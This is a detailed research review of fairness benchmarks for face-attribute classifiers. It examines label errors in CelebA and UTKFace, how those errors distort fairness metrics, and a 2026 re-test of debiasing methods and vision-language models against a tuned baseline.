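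Blond hair is less clear-cut than 90% agreement suggests, because most faces are obviously not blond and so are easy to agree on. CelebA labels about 15% of faces as blond. If each of Wu and colleagues' annotators marked the same share of the 1,000 faces, about 150, they agreed on only about 100 blond faces.

These error rates are large compared with the differences between debiasing methods. When two copies of a photo have opposite labels, one label must be wrong by any consistent standard, so at least 4.8% of the attractiveness labels in the duplicate pairs are wrong. At that rate, about 950 of CelebA's 19,962 test faces would have a wrong attractiveness label, whereas fair contrastive learning misclassified only about 100 more test faces than plain training did.

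CelebA's sex labels are good, but errors in them could still distort the accuracy measured on blond men. If 4.2% of the images labelled male show women, the test set has about 320 such images. If those women are blond as often as other women in CelebA, about 65 of the 180 test images labelled as blond men show women. The real number may be much smaller, because the 4.2% is based on 21 photos and Terhörst and colleagues found no errors in their sample. But every worst-subgroup accuracy on this task depends on those 180 photos, which one person could check in an hour.

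### Where UTKFace's labels come from

AICIP says the DEX algorithm estimated UTKFace's age, gender and ethnicity labels before a human checked them, but this account can't be complete. DEX is a set of networks that estimate age from a face. *IMDB-WIKI*, the page where its makers, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, distribute it, offers models for age and gender but none for ethnicity. The human annotator or another program may have assigned the ethnicity labels. The age models also cover only ages 0 to 100, while UTKFace's ages go up to 116.

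The other ages may come from captions. *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (2017), by the UTKFace team, describes collecting 7,670 faces through web searches such as "baby" or "15 years old", and taking age and gender from the caption or an age estimator. If the team built UTKFace the same way, some ages come from captions and others are a network's estimates based on appearance.

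There doesn't seem to be a published audit of UTKFace's labels like those of CelebA's. *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification* (2019) reports correcting "a few" wrong labels by hand but does not say how many. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) leaves out the ethnicity labels because they follow no accepted framework of race, ethnicity or skin type. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) lists the ethnicity labels as self-reported, but the description from AICIP, the lab that released UTKFace, contradicts this.

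Self-reported labels would not solve every problem either. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark, uses the race or colour that politicians declared in official records, but warns that electoral quotas and public funding rules may influence those declarations. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* points out that a label assigned from a photo records the annotator's perception. That is the right thing to record for some purposes, since people often discriminate according to the race they think someone is.

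### Ages cut at 35, ethnicity cut to white or other

Park and colleagues reduced UTKFace's ethnicity labels to Caucasian or not. *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) reports 10,078 White faces in the dataset and 13,627 with other labels. Of those 13,627, 33% are Black, 29% Indian, 25% Asian and 12% "Others".

Merging the non-white groups can hide most of a gap. If a classifier is right about 94% of every ethnic group except Black people, for whom it is right 84% of the time, its accuracy on the merged group is 90.7%, and the ten-point gap shrinks to 3.3 points. The gap would shrink further if the classifier were more accurate on Indian faces than on white ones. In Manzoor and Rattani's UTKFace results, Black women had the lowest accuracy of any subgroup, which a white/other comparison would have averaged with the accuracy on Asian and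 Indian women.

The 1,692 faces labeled "Others" in UTKFace are a problem for any split into two racial groups. Park and colleagues count them as not Caucasian, while *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) merges them with the White faces and calls the combined group Caucasian.

People find finer race categories harder to assign. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, reduced the seven groups of the FairFace dataset to three (Black, white, and neither) to make annotation less ambiguous, and added a "Cannot Determine" option. But broad categories are also applied inconsistently. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained a classifier on each of four face datasets that all use the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, and compared the classifiers' predictions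 on the same faces. The categories differed substantially between datasets. The classifiers agreed most often that a person labelled White was white when the person was blond. UTKFace was not one of the four, but its categories are just as loosely defined.

The cut at age 35 groups babies with 34-year-olds, and 35-year-olds with 90-year-olds. Predicting gender is probably much harder for babies than for adults, so a gap between the two age groups may have little to do with young adults. Labels near the cut are also unreliable. If errors in the age estimates have a standard deviation of five years, a 33-year-old ends up in the older group about a third of the time and a 20-year-old almost never. A human checker would not notice a two-year error. Basu and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out everyone aged 11 to 19.

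### When one group has more errors

Suppose a test set has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each sex is smiling. The labels for women are all correct, but the labellers marked 100 of the 500 smiling men as not smiling. One classifier is right about every face. Another has learned the labellers' errors and misclassifies the same 100 men.

| | Right about every face | Copies the labellers |
|---|---|---|
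| Accuracy measured on the labels | 95% | 100% |
| Equalized odds gap (summed) measured on the labels | 16.7 points | 0 points |
| True accuracy | 100% | 95% |
| True equalized odds gap (summed) | 0 points | 20 points |

The labels mark 600 men as not smiling. The perfect classifier correctly classifies 100 of them as smiling, so its measured false positive rate is 16.7% for men and zero for women. It therefore appears less accurate and less fair than the copying classifier, which fails smiling men. A developer who replaced the copying classifier with the perfect one would report a trade-off or a failure, even though accuracy and fairness had both improved.

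Networks copy labellers in this way. Wu and colleagues corrected CelebA's labels for "mouth slightly open". They checked 30% of the images by hand, including the whole test set, and used agreement among several classifiers to label much of the rest. The share of faces labelled open rose from 48% to 63%. They then trained four kinds of network on the original labels and on the corrected ones, and tested them on both.

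| Training and validation labels | Accuracy on original test labels | Accuracy on corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0–94.2% | 85.2–86.0% |
| Corrected | 85.3–86.1% | 95.2–95.5% |

A network trained on the corrected labels loses about nine points when scored on CelebA's original ones. Anyone with only the original labels would conclude that it was much worse. Heat maps for one of the networks showed a clear focus on the mouth after training on the corrected labels but not after training on the originals.

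The corrected labels are not perfect. At least 29% of the original "closed" mouth labels became "open", although the earlier audit had found only 21% of them wrong. Wu and colleagues had by then adopted a detailed definition that counts a mouth holding a straw or cigarette as open, which may explain the difference.

Label errors can make a gap look smaller while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted CelebA labels for a task in which a network marks out regions of an image. As the corruption level rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured on the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, but the gap on clean labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

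### ProbLog4Fairness

If a developer knows roughly how the labellers went wrong, training can allow for it. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, write down the suspected errors as rules with probabilities in ProbLog, a logic programming language. For wrong labels, the rules come to

P(supplied label is yes) = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f

where h is the network's probability that the true answer is yes, m is the chance that the labellers missed a true yes, and f is the chance that they marked a true no as yes. Both m and f can differ between sensitive groups. Training compares the left-hand side with the supplied label, and at test time the developer uses h alone. If m is high for a group, a "no" label on a face from that group is weak evidence, and the network learns less from it.

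On CelebA, Adriaensen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the original labels for "mouth slightly open" and measured its F1 on Wu and colleagues' corrected labels. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. Fine-tuning on the corrected labels instead raised F1 by 10.18%, which is the most that a method trained on the flawed labels could be expected to recover. They grouped the images by the presence or absence of smiling, blur and high cheekbones, because these attributes correlated with the labelling errors.

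The method recovered part of the lost F1 and moved the difference in average predicted probability between groups towards the difference in the corrected labels. That difference is a more sensible target than zero because people who smile open their mouths more often. Correcting for all three attributes at once worked much better on both measures than correcting for one. Fairness and accuracy improved together, as they did in the ABCFair benchmark on unbiased labels.

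The experiment did not include sex as an attribute, so it provides little evidence about the usual comparison of men and women. The method also needs estimates of m and f, which the experiment took from the corrected labels. A real project would need to relabel some images to get them, though not many. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that about 184 truly positive faces from a group are enough to estimate m for that group to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence.

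### Does random error leave the ranking alone?

Researchers who compare methods on flawed labels have a reasonable defence. If the errors are random and equally common in every group, they should lower everyone's score without changing which method comes first. For accuracy, this is correct. If each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the face, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

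If 10% of binary labels are flipped at random, two classifiers with true accuracies of 95% and 90% will have measured accuracies of about 86% and 82%. The difference shrinks, but apart from sampling noise, the order stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

Label errors can distort equalized odds because a wrong label moves a face into another subgroup. If CelebA's test labels for blond hair were correct and 1% of them were flipped at random for each sex, the men labeled blond would include about 178 who are blond and 75 who aren't, while 96% of the women labeled blond would be blond. A classifier that finds 90% of the blond people of each sex, with a false positive rate of 5% for both, would then appear to find 86.7% of the blond women but only 64.7% of the blond men, a 22-point gap caused entirely by the label errors. An otherwise identical classifier that found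 only 68% of the blond women would appear to have almost no gap, so label errors can also reverse the fairness ranking of methods.

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, tested the effect of random label errors on census, credit and text data. They flipped up to 30% of test labels at random and measured how much a fixed model's calibration error changed in the largest and smallest groups. The percentage change was larger for the smallest group in all six tasks, and they report the same pattern for other measures, including false positive rates. They did not test whether the errors changed the ranking of methods.

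CelebA's label errors are not random, at least for open mouths. A network trained on labels with random errors should learn the true pattern, since most labels are right, and then score higher on corrected labels than on the originals. The four networks in Wu and colleagues' experiment scored eight or nine points lower on the corrected labels. AFFACT was the most accurate of the four on the original labels and the least accurate on the corrected ones, but that reversal alone proves little because the four were within 0.2 points of each other on the original labels.

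Adriaensen and colleagues' second real-data experiment is better evidence. It used records of 856 students, with their actual exam results and the guesses of annotators whom earlier researchers had primed to be biased against male students. Rival debiasing methods looked better when scored on the biased guesses than on the exam results. Neither CelebA audit breaks its errors down by sex for attractiveness and blond hair, the usual debiasing targets, so no one can yet tell how much of a measured gap comes from the labels.

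## A 2026 re-test against a carefully tuned baseline

Weak baselines inflated several of the gains reported in earlier sections. In February 2026, Tan and colleagues published NH-Fair, a benchmark designed to address this problem. They re-tested thirteen methods on seven datasets and tuned the plain baseline as thoroughly as the methods compared with it.

### The same tuning effort for every method

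The seven datasets are CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace, Facet (also photographs of people), two sets of skin-lesion images, and Waterbirds, which consists of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. On CelebA, the target is wavy hair and the sensitive attribute is sex. On UTKFace, the target is gender and the sensitive attribute is race, simplified to white or non-white.

Nearly every method started from the same network, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. For each method on each dataset, Tan and colleagues used the validation images to run 100 to 200 searches over optimisers, learning rates, weight penalties and the method's own settings. They averaged the final scores over five runs. The project took over 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

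They also measured how much ordinary training choices matter in plain networks, with no debiasing. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, mattered most. They tested four common optimisers.

| Optimiser | CelebA accuracy | CelebA accuracy gap | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 86.57% | 6.76 | 91.95% | 3.30 |
| Adam | 86.11% | 7.89 | 92.75% | 2.26 |
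| AdamW | 86.48% | 7.67 | 92.85% | 2.72 |
| Adagrad | 86.65% | 7.33 | 92.84% | 3.59 |

On CelebA, switching from Adam to SGD narrows the accuracy gap between the sexes by 1.1 points. None of the thirteen methods narrowed the gap by that much relative to the tuned baseline. A team that trained its baseline with Adam and its own method with SGD could therefore report a fairness gain that came entirely from the optimiser. SGD does better than Adam on CelebA but worse on UTKFace.

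Batch size and weight penalties made less difference. Larger networks did not reliably narrow the gaps, but on UTKFace a plain ResNet-101 reached 93.70%, higher than any of the debiased ResNet-18 networks. So even the tuned baseline could have been stronger.

### Choosing which model to report

The search produced many trained models, but the results table reports only one setting per method. Tan and colleagues chose that setting in two steps, both using validation images.

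The first step picks the baseline. Suppose the search produced three plain networks:

| | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 84% | 90% |
| Network B | 82% | 92% |
| Network C | 83.5% | 91% |

The best accuracy any network reached is 84% for women and 92% for men. No single network reached both, but the pair serves as an ideal point. Networks A and B are each 2 points away from it. Network C is the closest, at √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.1 points, so it becomes the baseline.

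The second step compares each debiasing method's models with network C, one sensitive group at a time. There are four possible outcomes, which Tan and colleagues call zones:

- **Optimal:** both groups do better. If any models are in this zone, the rule picks the one with the smallest accuracy gap.
- **Sub-optimal:** the worse-off group gains and the better-off group loses. The rule turns to this zone only if the first is empty, and again picks the smallest gap.
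- **Degradation:** both groups lose. If nothing better exists, the rule picks the model closest to the baseline.
- **Unwanted:** the better-off group gains and the worse-off group loses. The rule never picks these.

Suppose a method produces one model with 84% accuracy for women and 91.2% for men, and another with 87% and 88%. The rule selects the first, although its gap of 7.2 points is barely narrower than the baseline's 7.5. The second has a gap of one point and, on CelebA's mix of 58% women, higher overall accuracy (87.4% against 87.0%), but the rule rejects it because accuracy for men falls three points below the baseline. Tan and colleagues defend this kind of veto with the example of medicine, where making a tool worse for some patients breaks the duty not to do harm, but the veto is harder to justify for a classifier that detects wavy hair.

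The first step made almost no difference for the plain baseline. Choosing by overall accuracy instead gave 86.56% and a gap of 6.90 on CelebA, compared with 86.57% and 6.76. Idrissi and colleagues found that the selection rule mattered a great deal, but they looked at the worst subgroup, which can be tiny. Men and women are both large groups, so overall accuracy already reflects how well a model does on each.

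### CelebA and UTKFace

Tan and colleagues report the worse-off group's accuracy and the accuracy gap between the two groups, so adding the two figures gives the other group's accuracy. The worse-off group can then be identified from the groups' shares of the images. It is women for wavy hair on CelebA and people not labelled white on UTKFace. The equalized odds gap here is the averaged version, which the paper reports as 100 minus the gap. Figures after "±" are standard deviations over the five runs.

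| CelebA: wavy hair, sex | Accuracy | Women | Men | Accuracy gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.57% ± 0.18 | 83.76% | 90.52% | 6.76 ± 0.34 | 18.09 ± 0.58 |
| Random augmentation | 86.72% ± 0.19 | 83.89% | 90.69% | 6.80 ± 0.44 | 18.27 ± 1.12 |
| Fair contrastive learning | 85.61% ± 0.14 | 82.56% | 89.91% | 7.35 ± 0.59 | 14.55 ± 1.44 |
| Gap regularisation | 85.62% ± 0.59 | 83.17% | 89.07% | 5.90 ± 0.89 | 6.06 ± 5.76 |
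| Group DRO | 86.12% ± 0.17 | 83.50% | 89.81% | 6.31 ± 0.51 | 21.27 ± 1.30 |
| Last-layer retraining | 86.58% ± 0.15 | 83.78% | 90.52% | 6.74 ± 0.41 | 18.17 ± 0.71 |

Gap regularisation adds a penalty on the fairness gap to the training loss. It made by far the largest change, raising the equalized odds score from 81.91 to 93.94 and lowering accuracy from 86.57% to 85.62%. Both changes are larger than the standard deviations. The effect varied widely between runs. The mean gap was 6.06 with a standard deviation of 5.76, so at least one of the five runs must have left a gap of ten points or more. Accuracy fell for both sexes, by about 1.5 points for men and 0.6 for women, which is the levelling down that Zietlow and colleagues described.

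Fair contrastive learning also traded accuracy for fairness. It narrowed the equalized odds gap by 3.5 points and lost about one point of accuracy, and both changes exceed the standard deviations. In Park and colleagues' experiment on attractiveness, it narrowed the gap by 21 points and lost half a point of accuracy. The tasks differ, but part of the reason for the smaller improvement here may be the selection rule, which is based only on accuracy.

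Group DRO widened the equalized odds gap by 3.2 points, more than twice the larger standard deviation. Last-layer retraining matched the baseline almost exactly on every measure. Tan and colleagues describe the retraining images as balanced across sensitive groups. If that means equal numbers of men and women, but not of wavy-haired men and wavy-haired women, there is no reason to expect retraining to weaken the link between sex and wavy hair. Defining groups by sex alone could also explain the Group DRO result. Group DRO did little to narrow the equalized odds gap on Waterbirds either, leaving it at 32.7 points against the baseline's 33.5, although Sagawa and colleagues introduced that dataset in the same paper as their version of the method.

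None of random augmentation's differences from the baseline on CelebA exceeds the standard deviations.

| UTKFace: gender, race | Accuracy | Not white | White | Accuracy gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92.75% ± 0.54 | 91.78% | 94.04% | 2.26 ± 0.65 | 2.38 ± 0.53 |
| Random augmentation | 93.19% ± 0.31 | 92.19% | 94.53% | 2.34 ± 0.59 | 2.38 ± 0.46 |
| Fair contrastive learning | 93.52% ± 0.50 | 92.62% | 94.72% | 2.10 ± 0.77 | 2.56 ± 1.29 |
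| Gap regularisation | 92.53% ± 0.88 | 91.70% | 93.61% | 1.91 ± 0.59 | 1.90 ± 0.61 |
| Group DRO | 92.45% ± 0.39 | 91.41% | 93.85% | 2.44 ± 0.99 | 2.94 ± 0.63 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.73% ± 0.58 | 91.60% | 94.23% | 2.63 ± 0.83 | 2.61 ± 0.87 |

On UTKFace, fair contrastive learning raised accuracy by 0.8 points, both overall and for people not labelled white. No other difference, including any change in either gap, was larger than the standard deviations.

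The paper's main results table has errors in its UTKFace rows. It lists the worse-off group's accuracy under random augmentation as 93.19%, the same as the overall accuracy, which is impossible when the two groups' accuracies differ by 2.3 points. The entries for Mixup and an adversarial method have the same error, and the entry for gap regularisation is also wrong. The appendix and a second table in the main text both give 92.19% for random augmentation, and the figures above come from the appendix.

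Reductions in the accuracy gap are hard to detect on UTKFace. The baseline's gap is 2.3 points, and a test set of a tenth of the dataset, about 2,370 images, gives the gap a standard error of about one point from sampling alone.

### Do the gains survive on new images?

The selection rule uses validation images, so a method that looks harmless on them can still be harmful on the test images. Tan and colleagues counted how often each method fell in the same zone on both sets.

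| Method | Test zones over seven datasets: optimal, sub-optimal, degradation, unwanted | Same zone on validation and test |
|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | 7, 0, 0, 0 | 7 of 7 |
| Fair contrastive learning | 4, 1, 2, 0 | 5 of 7 |
| Group DRO | 1, 1, 5, 0 | 4 of 7 |
| Gap regularisation | 0, 2, 5, 0 | 2 of 7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 2, 1, 3, 1 | 2 of 7 |

Last-layer retraining dropped the most between validation and test images. It was better for both groups on all seven datasets in validation, but on only two in testing. This is probably because the method refits its last layer on held-out images. If Tan and colleagues used the validation images for that, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, they chose the settings on images the layer had already seen. Fair contrastive learning dropped from six optimal results in validation to four in testing.

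Gap regularisation worsened performance for both groups on five of the seven test sets. This is easier to see against a tuned baseline, because a weak baseline leaves room for improvement that can hide the penalty's harm.

Random augmentation (RandAugment), which also did well in Zietlow and colleagues' experiments, is the exception. Tan and colleagues left out its colour distortions, which could change a person's apparent skin type. Each of its gains on the two face datasets is within the noise, but it came out ahead in all seven comparisons, which is hard to attribute to luck. A method no different from the baseline would come out ahead for both groups at most about half the time, and seven times in a row less than once in a hundred tries. One of the seven was close to a tie, because the worse-off group's score on one of the skin-lesion sets did not improve.

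Random augmentation improves accuracy for both groups. The paper's abstract says that it "consistently delivers parity gains", but the accuracy gap between groups was wider than the baseline's on five of the seven datasets, including CelebA and UTKFace. A method can be in the optimal zone without narrowing the gap, as long as neither group loses accuracy.

Debiasing worked much better on Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining raised accuracy from 85.6% to 89.8% and cut the equalized odds gap from 33.5 points to 2.2. Several other methods also improved both. Tan and colleagues conclude that a misleading background may be easier to correct than differences between groups of people, and that researchers who rely on such datasets may overrate their methods.

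### Objections to the re-test

Tan and colleagues tested only one task on each face dataset. They chose attributes on which the models showed a clear disparity and left out blond hair, the task on which Group DRO and last-layer retraining became well known. Wavy hair was also one of the less reliable labels in Wu and colleagues' audit. The results on wavy hair don't overturn those on blond hair.

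The CelebA split is a second problem. Tan and colleagues divided the images at random, 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing, instead of using the official split by person. Nearly everyone in the test images therefore also appears in the training images, which can inflate the scores.

The most serious objection is that Tan and colleagues selected models by accuracy gap, which misses much of the disparity here. On CelebA, the baseline's accuracy gap is 6.8 points and its equalized odds gap is 18.1. They tried settings of each method that targeted equalized odds or the worst subgroup, but still chose among them by accuracy gap. Group DRO's reported model has a slightly narrower accuracy gap than the baseline but a wider equalized odds gap. Another setting in the search might have had a wider accuracy gap and a narrower equalized odds gap.

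The no-harm rule also applies only to whole sensitive groups, so a model could misclassify more wavy-haired men than the baseline and still pass if it classified enough other men correctly. The paper doesn't report worst-subgroup accuracy, the measure on which Group DRO and last-layer retraining reportedly have an advantage.

Under this rule, a method cannot easily score well by making everyone worse off, which is the problem that has most undermined earlier comparisons. Using equalized odds to break ties within the optimal zone would keep this advantage and answer much of the objection.

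### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

An earlier attempt to compare methods on equal terms used far more runs and much less tuning. In *FFB* (the Fair Fairness Benchmark), Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) ran 45,079 experiments to compare methods that act during training, such as fairness penalties and adversarial training, on tables of personal data and on CelebA and UTKFace. They varied the strength of each method over a wide range but used the same optimiser and learning rate throughout.

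They found a trade-off nearly everywhere. Increasing a penalty usually made the classifier fairer but less accurate, and developers could control the balance. Adversarial training was the exception because its results were too scattered to show a pattern. Penalizing statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute gave the best trade-off overall, although it worked less well on images than on tabular data.

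Han and colleagues' baseline for wavy hair on CelebA reached 82.5% accuracy, with an equalized odds gap between the sexes of 52.7 points when the two differences are added. Tan and colleagues' tuned baseline reached 86.6%, with a gap of 36.2 points on the same scale. Han and colleagues shrank the photos to 48 by 48 pixels, which can't show much of the texture of hair, while Tan and colleagues used 224 by 224 and a pretrained network. So better images and better training removed about 16 points of the gap without any debiasing, and fair contrastive learning removed about 7 more.

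### The same recipe, a different random seed

Neural networks start from random weights and see their training images in random order, so two runs of the same training procedure produce different classifiers. These usually have similar accuracy but may differ considerably in fairness. Over ten runs with different data splits and seeds, Han and colleagues' baseline for predicting wavy hair had a standard deviation of 0.8 points in accuracy and 4.3 points in the equalized odds gap. For predicting age on UTKFace, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the standard deviations were 0.7 and 4.1 points.

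Some of that extra variation is measurement noise, because a gap is the difference between rates measured on smaller sets of images. But Savani, White and Govindarajulu, in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, also found that the bias of trained networks varied much more than their accuracy with the random seed for the starting weights.

One of the debiasing methods in Savani and colleagues' 2020 paper exploits this. It multiplies every weight in a trained network by a random number close to one, then measures the accuracy and bias of the result on validation images. It repeats this many times and keeps the most accurate network whose bias is below a chosen limit. They report that the method did well on many datasets and fairness measures, and they recommend it as a baseline. If random changes to the weights can produce a fairer network, then training many versions of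 a debiasing method can produce one too, whether or not the method works.

Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of the variation to the order of the training data. Networks' predictions on under-represented groups keep shifting during training, so the result depends on which examples came last. By changing the order for a single epoch, they could control accuracy on each group while barely affecting overall accuracy.

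Ganesh and colleagues conclude that gaps from single training runs are unreliable evidence about fairness. The five runs used in NH-Fair are better, but the results for gap regularisation on CelebA show that even five can leave a wide margin of error. Tan and colleagues' runs also differ in their test images. CLIP has fixed weights and always gives the same answer for the same photo, yet its accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.41 points on both CelebA and UTKFace, and zero on FairFace. The test images for CelebA and UTKFace must therefore have changed between runs, so the standard deviations on those datasets are a better guide to the total uncertainty than those in most earlier papers.

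### Vision-language models

Tan and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which have learned from huge collections of images and text. Like the zero-shot models in Dehdashtian and colleagues' comparison, they were not trained on the task. CLIP and BLIP-2 score how well a caption such as "a photo of a person with wavy hair" fits the picture. The others are given a question about the picture and answer in words.

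| | CelebA accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equalized odds gap | UTKFace accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained baseline | 86.6% | 6.8 | 18.1 | 92.8% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| CLIP | 74.1% | 16.0 | 16.3 | 96.7% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 47.4% | 18.1 | 2.8 | 94.2% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 44.8% | 20.8 | 2.6 | 97.1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.8% | 4.7 | 7.3 | 96.8% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
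| Gemma 3 27B | 74.0% | 4.5 | 7.2 | 97.3% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7% | 7.6 | 15.2 | 97.0% | 1.7 | 1.7 |

On UTKFace, all the models beat the trained network for both racial groups. This fits Dehdashtian and colleagues' finding that better networks also tend to be fairer. The models' training data may have included some of these public photos, a risk that Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

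On CelebA none of them matched the trained network. BLIP-2 and LLaVA did worse than answering "not wavy" for every face, which would be right 68% of the time. LLaVA was right for only a third of the men, most of whom don't have wavy hair, so it was evidently calling most faces wavy. That is also why its equalized odds gap of 2.6 points looks excellent.

The poor accuracy may reflect CelebA's labels as much as the models. A trained network can learn what CelebA's labellers meant by "wavy" from about 160,000 examples, which a model without that training lacks.

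The guess depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When Tan and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B about wavy hair in three ways, its accuracy was 66.2%, 63.8% and 74.8%, and its accuracy gap was 1.8, 3.9 and 23.6 points. A single prompt therefore can't establish how fair a model is on CelebA, although the paper describes fairness as broadly consistent across prompts apart from a few extreme cases. Larger models weren't necessarily fairer. LLaVA's accuracy gap on CelebA grew from 5.9 points in its smallest version to 20.8 in its largest.

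The re-test included two methods for debiasing CLIP. FairerCLIP barely changed the results on CelebA. SFID cut the equalized odds gap from 16.3 to 4.3 points, but it lowered accuracy by two points and left an accuracy gap of 13.7 points.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones. Newer work covers different questions. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested vision-language models on decisions in hiring, law and healthcare. Some of its questions, such as whether someone is qualified or dangerous, can't be answered from a face, so a model should decline. Models routinely answered anyway, and the weakest did so on 99% of such questions.

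Khazaie and colleagues point out that measuring gaps between groups would miss this, because a model that judges everyone's character from their face can treat all groups alike. A small gap can also hide a large relative difference. If a model labels 1% of one group and 4% of another as threats, the gap is only three percentage points, but the second group gets the label four times as often.
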